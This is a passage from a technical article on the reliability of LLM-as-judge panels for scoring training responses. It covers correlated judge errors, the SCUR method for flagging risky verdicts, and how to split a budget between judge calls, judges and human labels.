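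Yagubyan's study covers only 29 tasks and two small models from one company, so other judges may need more or fewer calls.

### What a panel buys

The finding that nine judges were worth only about two independent votes comes from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a test of nine models from seven families on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each dataset had 1,000 examples, with labels from 100 people for each. For any two judges, Kohli marked each example as right or wrong for both and computed the correlation between their errors. The average was 0.39 on the main dataset. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is then:

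effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average error correlation)

For nine judges this gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Five judges already give about 2.0, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

In the invented example, eight judges with uncorrelated errors had a reliability of 0.80. If their errors had a correlation of 0.39, their reliability would be 0.52.

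The panel was hardly better than its best member on the main dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and worse on the other two (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%). When all nine judges agreed on the main dataset, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or using a standard statistical method to combine their votes, closed at most 11% of the gap to what independent judges would have achieved.

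Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the most common human answer counted as correct. But the result was similar on RewardBench, where the task is much closer to choosing between responses. On 1,000 pairs, the nine judges were again worth about two votes, and the panel chose correctly 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for its best member.

Choosing judges from different companies may help a little. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check product data for online shops, and its 21 combinations of models and instructions were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The panel did better than any single judge, and the average error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a much smaller difference between same-family and cross-family pairs, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different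 companies. A team should therefore measure the correlation on its own labelled responses rather than assume that models with different names are independent.

### Flagging doubtful decisions

A team that can't label every decision can try to find the ones most likely to be wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, describe a method, SCUR, that does this without needing to know the correct answers. It fits a statistical model of the judges' behaviour to the probability each judge gives to each answer winning. It then looks for three warning signs: the panel has no clear favourite, individual judges are unsure or depart from what the others' verdicts predict, and the preference changes when the order of the answers or the judge's instructions change.

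SCUR converts each sign to a percentile between 0 and 1 and combines them:

risk = 1 − ∛((1 − ambiguity) × (1 − mismatch) × (1 − sensitivity))

In one case, three of five judges preferred the wrong answer. The percentiles were 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75, giving a risk of 0.79, so the method would send the decision to a person.

Across five benchmarks, the panels' majority verdicts were wrong 27% of the time on average. Among the half that SCUR rated least risky, 14.7% were wrong. The best simpler method uses only the uncertainty in the panel's average probability, and 17.4% of the half it rated least risky were wrong. SCUR also beat the simpler methods when at least 80% of the judges agreed.

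That is a modest improvement, and about one in seven of the supposedly safe decisions was still wrong. A bias that every judge shares under every condition would produce none of the warning signs. Ba and colleagues did not train a model with the method. For now, it is most clearly useful in best-of-n sampling, where people could check the riskiest choices.

### Calls, judges or labels?

As in the invented example, calling a second judge of the same accuracy and price helps more than calling the first one again. The table applies Sunkavalli's variance estimates to comparisons between essays on the same prompt. The last column assumes the same errors but a tenth of the variation in quality, which may be closer to the variation among several responses from one policy.

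| Scoring plan | Reliability, student essays | Reliability, a tenth of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one call | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| One judge, three calls | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| One judge, unlimited calls | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Three judges, one call each | 0.88 | 0.43 |

These figures are probably too optimistic, especially for the panel, because they count anything the judges agree on as real quality. A reliability of 0.72 would imply a correlation of 0.85 with true quality, but the judges' correlations with the human marks were between 0.47 and 0.56. Unreliable human marks explain part of the difference. The rest may come from errors that the judges share, which more calls and more judges would not have revealed.

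A trusted label usually costs far more than a judge call, but the team pays for it only once, while each extra judge costs money on every training response. A run of 1,000 steps with 64 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt needs 512,000 calls to one judge. Using three judges instead would add more than a million calls.

For most teams, the first few hundred labels are therefore the best use of the budget. A team can use them to find the best single judge, which matched or beat the whole panel in Kohli's tests, and to check whether adding a second judge improves on that judge's choices. Once the team has a rough estimate of label reliability, labelling new prompts is slightly more informative than labelling the same responses again. With a label reliability of 0.5 and a true correlation of 0.59, single labels on 200 prompts give a standard error of about 0.048, compared with 0.054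 for double labels on 100. Calling the same judge repeatedly makes sense when the audit shows that call noise is large and the other available judges are clearly worse or more expensive.
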